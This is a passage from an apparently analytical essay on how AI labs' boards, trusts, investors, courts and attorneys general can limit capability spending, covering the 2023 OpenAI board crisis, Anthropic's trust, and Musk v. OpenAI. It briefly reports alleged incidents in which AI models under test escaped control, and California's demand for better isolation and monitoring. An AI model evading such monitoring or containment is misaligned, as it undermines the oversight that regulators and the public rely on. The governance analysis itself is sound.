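On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors told Sam Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and removing him from the board. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, heard about the dismissal only minutes beforehand.

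Investors and senior managers pressed the board to reverse its decision. Fried and Reiter recount an exchange in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it couldn't be their duty "to allow the company to die". One director answered that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission".

The director was probably right legally, because a nonprofit that exists to make AGI go well doesn't have to preserve a business that undermines that goal. But the argument was unlikely to persuade employees who owned valuable shares in the business.

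On 19 November the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman.

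The board gave in on 22 November without a court order or a stockholder vote, although it had seemed to have complete control. Altman returned as chief executive, and every remaining director except Adam D'Angelo agreed to leave. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

People still disagree about why OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive. Fried and Reiter attribute the dismissal at least partly to safety concerns, while Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not safety. The two explanations overlap somewhat, because a board can't supervise safety if it can't rely on its chief executive for information, and OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened.

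The crisis is also an imperfect test of a spending limit, because the board never tried to cut a budget. Dismissing a popular chief executive with a vague explanation probably angered the staff more than postponing a training run would have. But a board that made deep, lasting cuts to training could face the same threat. Employees' shares would lose value, and a richer company could offer them all jobs and chips within days.

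### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter, corporate law scholars at Harvard, draw a different lesson from the crisis. They study what they call mission guardians, people whom investors didn't choose but who can override them for the sake of a mission. They argue that these guardians can harm both investors and the mission by doing too much, not only by doing too little, which is the usual worry.

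They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Patagonia has guardians but no outside investors to override. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk has both, but the foundation that controls it depends on its profits, so the foundation and the investors want much the same thing.

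Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. It agreed to a separate board to protect the ice cream maker's social mission and brand. Independent directors controlled that board and chose their own successors. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements privately.

In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the dispute led to years of lawsuits. Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars during the dispute, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, though the dispute may not have caused the whole fall.

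The directors didn't get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new owner imposed term limits that forced out the chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned instead of signing the new owner's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court. (Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

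Fried and Reiter see the same double failure at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, Altman stayed, and Sutskever and Murati, who reportedly cared more about safety, later left to start competing companies.

This part of Fried and Reiter's argument is weaker. The crisis frightened OpenAI's investors for a week, but the company's valuation rose from a little over $80 billion beforehand to $852 billion in March 2026. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have had motives other than safety, in which case the episode is less evidence of the dangers of pursuing a mission. They also acknowledge that they have few cases.

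In both cases the guardians lost. Unilever bypassed the Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's staff forced its directors out. Sales in Israel might well have stopped if Unilever had been unable to bypass the board, and Altman would probably have stayed fired if OpenAI's employees had had no other jobs to go to. The same evidence therefore supports the opposite complaint, that guardians have too little power to carry out their decisions. Both boards were insulated only from investors' votes, although Fried and Reiter call them "fully insulated".

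### The case for a trust that investors can end

Before the listing, Anthropic's investors had the power to end the trust. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and approve of it. They think the mere possibility of its use would discourage the trust's directors from acting unreasonably, and that investors would be unlikely to use it if humanity were really in danger.

The invented case shows a problem with that reassurance. Skipping the safeguards leaves the shareholders $1.75 billion better off on average, which gives them a motive to believe the director who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. Believing her is enough for them to vote against the trustees, even if they don't want a catastrophe. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes it more likely that guardians will do too little.

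John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who advised on the trust, make the designers' case for it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They present the trust as a refinement of the public benefit corporation (PBC). Directors who owe their seats to investors have little reason to consider the public at investors' expense. The trust gives the power to choose most directors to trustees who, according to Anthropic, have no financial interest in the company.

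The lawyers called the stockholders' power to change the trust a "failsafe". They planned for the required majority to grow over time, as the trustees gained experience and the technology became more powerful. This is a sensible way to try out an untested institution, because investors could correct an early mistake fairly easily, but the trust would become harder to change as the stakes rose. The founders' new voting power makes it less clear whether changing the trust is still getting harder, as the lawyers intended.

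Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that during the OpenAI crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. A similar confrontation remains possible, however. The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, but the directors they choose make up a majority of the board, which normally chooses the chief executive.

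### The case that guardians are too weak

Most academic critics, several of whom Fried and Reiter cite, worry about the opposite failure. Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar, argued after the OpenAI crisis that even creative structures will struggle to "tame the profit motive" at companies that need so much outside money. Gad Weiss adds that investors can attach conditions to each new round of funding, that big technology partners have their own interests, and that a valuable founder can block a focus on safety. An unsigned *Harvard Law Review* note calls employees with shares "superstakeholders" and argues that they will care more about profit than the mission. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir think directors appointed for the public interest have "largely symbolic" influence, because they usually have neither stockholders' votes nor money behind them.

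That last criticism is partly resolved by the trust, since Class T carries real votes for a majority of the board. But Weiss's point about founders now applies more strongly. Anthropic's founders used to have influence mainly because the company needed them, and now they also have 50.1% of the general votes.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves. They are not neutral, because they lost the fight over his dismissal, but few people have seen more closely what a board can do with full legal power and little support.

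The evidence on capability investment favors the critics who think guardians are too weak, since neither lab's guardians appear to have publicly ordered a lasting cut in training. Fried and Reiter's warning is still useful because it shows how a badly prepared attempt to intervene could leave a lab with less oversight than before.

### When people can leave

A board can order its staff not to train a model, but the staff can quit. If the hypothetical company's directors refuse the training run, its engineers might join a new company and train the same model there without safeguards.

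If the probability of that is q, refusing the run has an expected harm of q × $10 billion, compared with $5 billion for training with the safeguards. Refusing does less expected harm only if q is below one half. A board that expected most of its engineers to leave and build the model elsewhere would do less harm by approving the run and insisting on the safeguards.

Fried and Reiter think this threat will help deter OpenAI's present directors from holding back its research. Those directors face little pressure from investors' votes. Holders of two-thirds of the shares not owned by the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. The Foundation's own shares don't count in that vote, so selling some of those shares wouldn't make its directors easier to remove.

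The threat of staff leaving for a rival is less serious if they agree with the board, or if no rival has enough chips for them. In 2023 Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff both jobs and computing power. Today several companies could, though perhaps none could take in a whole lab at once. A stock market listing lets employees sell their shares, so they have less to lose if growth slows, but they can also more easily afford to quit.

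Anthropic's investors have less immediate leverage over the company than OpenAI's investors had in 2023. They can sell their shares, but Anthropic raised enough money in 2026 to operate for a while without more from them. A board that planned a long slowdown would still have to worry about raising capital later.

Computing suppliers can have influence without votes. Anthropic's Class N shares give its business partners almost no votes, but Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when it helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal. Most of Anthropic's large computing contracts run for years, which should make it harder for suppliers to withdraw over a board decision.

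A board has the most practical power over decisions that are modest, temporary and well explained. OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models without reported pushback, and Anthropic's share price rose when it postponed its next training run. Telling thousands of researchers that the company will stay behind its rivals for years would be a very different decision. Directors who wanted to do that would first need to win over much of the staff and have a chief executive ready who agreed with them.

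Anthropic's employees might strengthen the trustees' position. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need employees' support to overrule the trust, employees who thought a training run too dangerous could protect the trustees by voting against overruling them, without threatening to leave.

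## Who can enforce a limit in court

If the people who control a lab's board all favour spending more on capabilities, anyone who thinks the board has broken its duties must go to court. They need standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, and must ask for something a judge can order. In the hypothetical case, the bystanders who bear most of the risk would probably have no standing until the model had harmed them.

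### Stockholders

A stockholder who thinks a PBC's directors ignored the public's interests can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, she and any co-plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares.

Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier for stockholders to sue. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company costs $30 billion, but since 19 November about 24,000 shares have been enough, worth about $2 million at the $83 offering price. OpenAI isn't listed, so its stockholders would together need 2%, or about $17 billion of shares at its March valuation of $852 billion. Microsoft could meet that test alone, but it sells computing power to OpenAI and is unlikely to object to how much OpenAI buys.

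The lower threshold matters because large investors have little reason to bring this kind of suit. Someone with $2 million of shares in the invented company owns 0.0004% of it. When the board skips the safeguards, shareholders gain $1.75 billion on average, of which she gets $7,000. A suit would cost her far more than that in legal fees and, if it succeeded, would slightly lower the value of her shares. But a foundation or a rich individual worried about AI could buy the shares in order to sue, and would still own them afterwards.

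A stockholder who wants to sue must generally have owned shares when the board made the decision, because most such suits are derivative, meaning that she sues on the company's behalf. She must also ask the board to bring the suit itself or show why asking would be pointless. She can't avoid the ownership threshold by suing for her own injury instead. In 2019, section 367 of the Delaware Code (*Derivative suits*, 2019) mentioned only derivative suits, but the current text covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

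The threshold applies only to suits to enforce the balancing duty. A *Caremark* claim that directors knowingly failed to monitor the company rests on a different duty, so the owner of a single share could probably bring one. The same may be true of a claim that OpenAI's directors broke the rule against considering profit in safety decisions, because that rule comes from the company's certificate of incorporation, not the balancing duty.

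A stockholder who won a balancing case would probably get an order stopping the run, since Delaware law largely protects directors from paying damages for a failure to balance. If the board had never considered the public, the judge might only tell it to decide again, and the directors could then approve the same run after a better discussion. She would also have little case law to rely on. The stockholders in *Drakes Landing*, the July 2026 ruling on MPower, complained about price and lost, so the case is not an example of a court making a PBC pursue its public benefit.

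### Attorneys general

A charity has no stockholders, so a state's attorney general can sue its directors on the public's behalf, as Delaware's did in *Oberly v. Kirby*. An attorney general could allege that the OpenAI Foundation's directors had let the business endanger the charity's purpose, and ask a court to order a change of course, make the directors repay money or remove them. This power doesn't apply to Anthropic, which isn't a charity, and Delaware's PBC statute gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the balance it requires.

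California and Delaware can also rely on what OpenAI promised them in 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general claimed that the concessions the state secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". If OpenAI's directors weighed profit in a safety decision, California could argue that OpenAI had broken the agreement, which is a narrower question than what a charity for all of humanity ought to do. California also has ways to gather evidence that a stockholder lacks. OpenAI's leaders must meet the attorney general's staff regularly, and Not For Private Gain notes that the attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

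But when California sued OpenAI in November, it made neither argument its main claim. It sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, which are not charity-law claims. Attorney General Bonta had already announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and then, around the end of September, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into its security incidents, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the suit, he complained that OpenAI had answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

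California may have chosen unfair competition and nuisance claims because they are easier to prove. The state can support them with OpenAI's public statements and its agents' actions, whereas to show that directors put profit before the mission, it would need to know what they discussed. The state has already named the Foundation as a defendant, and plaintiffs can often add claims later.

The nuisance claim comes closer than the other to a limit on capability investment. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California argues that the harm unsafe model testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society. A judge who considered that argument would have to weigh a lab's activity against its dangers, which a Delaware judge reviewing a board's decision would normally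 refuse to do. But the state objects to how OpenAI tests its models, not to how many it trains. An order would probably require better isolation and monitoring, which would slow capability work only until those safeguards were built. OpenAI could then train at any scale it could afford.

The size of the penalties would depend on how a court counted violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both OpenAI companies, they would together owe $400,000. If it instead counted a million customers who had each received a misleading assurance about safety, each company would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but the profit from testing models that weren't yet on sale would be hard to calculate.

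News coverage of the case mentions no similar action by Delaware's attorney general. Nobody can force an attorney general to sue, and California has a financial reason to be careful. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued one of those companies, but asking a judge to cap either company's growth would put much more of that money at risk than asking for safer testing.

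### Donors

Donors who give to a charity outright usually can't sue over how it spends the money, because the money is no longer theirs and the attorney general is supposed to supervise its use. They have a better case if they set written conditions or kept a right to enforce them.

Even then, the remedy covers only her gift. Suppose a donor gave a lab's parent charity $50 million solely for safety research, and the charity spent the money on a training run. A court could order the charity to restore the $50 million, but the lab could pay for the run with investors' money instead.

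Elon Musk tried to win much more than the return of his gifts.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to keep using them for its original charitable purpose. He said the defendants had breached that trust by building a for-profit business and enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

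Musk asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to block OpenAI's conversion until the court had decided the case. In March 2025 she refused but offered him an early trial (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, six months before the trial began. By the time of the trial, Musk was asking the court to undo a finished transaction, which is usually harder than preventing one.

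Musk wanted $150 billion for a charitable trust, an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure, and Altman's removal, according to Fortune (2026). None of these demands was a limit on spending, but a company that had to return to its old structure would probably have struggled to raise tens of billions of dollars for new models. Musk's demands might therefore have restricted OpenAI's capability investment more than any other claim described here.

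The trial opened on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. WSOC-TV reported that Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers. She used an advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind her, because judges decide claims of this kind.

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the related unjust enrichment claim, according to The Free Press Journal. Given when he sued, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022, as International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported. Musk said he didn't understand the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. OpenAI answered that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner.

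Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict in court that day and confirmed this in a written order on 20 May, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case.

Under the verdict form, jurors first decided whether each claim was too late and skipped the remaining questions if it was. So neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or departed from its founding purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jury also didn't consider whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should have counted against him. OpenAI therefore can't cite the verdict as proof that it kept to its mission. The court also never found that the defendants had stolen a charity, though Musk said afterwards that the only question was when they had done it.

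Musk immediately announced an appeal, but he normally can't file one while other parts of the case continue, and his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still pending. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. According to Mondaq, by mid-August she had not done so and he had not filed an appeal. Later news coverage doesn't appear to report either a judgment or an appeal. Some articles mention an appeal in a different case, which Musk's company xAI brought over trade secrets. In July the judge also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, so the question about OpenAI's purpose may never be answered in this case.

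If the appeal goes ahead, the judges will review Gonzalez Rogers's own decision, and the jury's verdict will formally carry no weight. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts have "no standing" with a higher court. That probably doesn't help Musk much, because the date by which he should have known is largely a question of fact, and appeal courts tend to defer to trial judges on facts.

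Filing too late would be less of a problem for a claim about capability investment, because a board that approves a dangerous training run next year makes a new decision that somebody can challenge promptly. California also gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust. The bigger obstacle for a donor is that hardly any of the money OpenAI now spends on training came from donations.

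### Members of the public

Members of the public can't enforce the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors, and a charity's intended beneficiaries usually can't sue it merely because it exists for their benefit. Both groups can ask an attorney general to act. The advocacy group Public Citizen, for example, asked California's attorney general to review OpenAI's nonprofit status, citing Musk's allegations.

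People can sue over injuries a model has already caused. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI nearly caused Lines's death and that it had compressed months of safety testing into one week. In a case like this, a rushed schedule is evidence that the company was careless. If Lines wins damages, OpenAI will have a reason to test more thoroughly, but the court won't have ruled on how quickly OpenAI may build its next model.

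California is using its unfair competition law against OpenAI. Private individuals can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, but the attorney general doesn't have to meet that condition.

Customers who want faster progress can point to a financial loss more easily than people who fear that AI companies are moving too fast, because the latter have not lost anything yet. The four subscribers suing AI companies over an alleged slowdown, for example, can say they paid for a service that became less valuable.

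### Misleading investors

A claimant who can't challenge a lab's spending may still be able to challenge what the lab said about it. Anthropic's listing gives its investors more ways to do this. If the prospectus contained an important false statement, people who bought shares in the offering can recover losses from the company under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. For statements made since the listing, investors would generally have to show that the company lied or was reckless about the truth.

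Suppose the invented company had told investors that it used every available safeguard, but then skipped the $2 billion ones. If its shares fell by 10% when this became public, investors would lose $50 billion and have a strong claim. If the company had instead warned them that it might skip safeguards to keep up with rivals, they would have little to sue over, even though the training run would be just as dangerous. Anthropic's prospectus warns about catastrophic risk, which gives the company some of this protection.

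Vague language also protects a company, because courts often treat a phrase such as "responsible development" as too general for investors to rely on. A statement that a particular test took place offers less protection because it is either true or false.

Investors also need to have lost money, so they have no claim if reckless spending raises the share price. When they win, the company pays, so its remaining shareholders lose money and the people the model endangered get nothing.

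### Broken promises to the public

States can sue over misleading statements to consumers even when no investor has lost money. Florida brought such a suit against several OpenAI companies and Altman personally in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 2015 promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and attributes ChatGPT's alleged harms to a "quest to win the AI arms race". The suit has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land.

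If a short account by TokenFeed is right, Florida also alleges that OpenAI gave only 1% to 2% of its computing power to safety instead of the 20% it had promised. That would be an unusually direct challenge to how a lab divides its resources. But Florida's consumer law is about deception, so the state would have to show that the pledge could mislead ordinary ChatGPT users, most of whom have probably never heard of it. A lab that had never promised a percentage could give 1% of its computing power to safety without facing this claim.

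At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by mid-November, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those suits mostly concern harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. They could make it expensive to release a careless product, but similar suits may not limit a model that a company uses only for its own research, since no consumers are misled.

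Laws such as California's SB 53 let regulators penalize a lab that breaks its published safety framework, but these penalties similarly can't enforce a spending limit unless the framework sets one.

The state suits might restrict capability investment more through a settlement than through a judgment. Companies often agree to terms that a judge would be unlikely to impose, as OpenAI did with California and Delaware in 2025. To end the current case, California could ask OpenAI to reserve a fixed share of its computing power for monitoring, or to get an outside evaluator's approval before any training run above a certain size. If a court adopted those terms as an order, OpenAI could not change them on its own, and the state could ask the same judge to enforce them if the company broke them.
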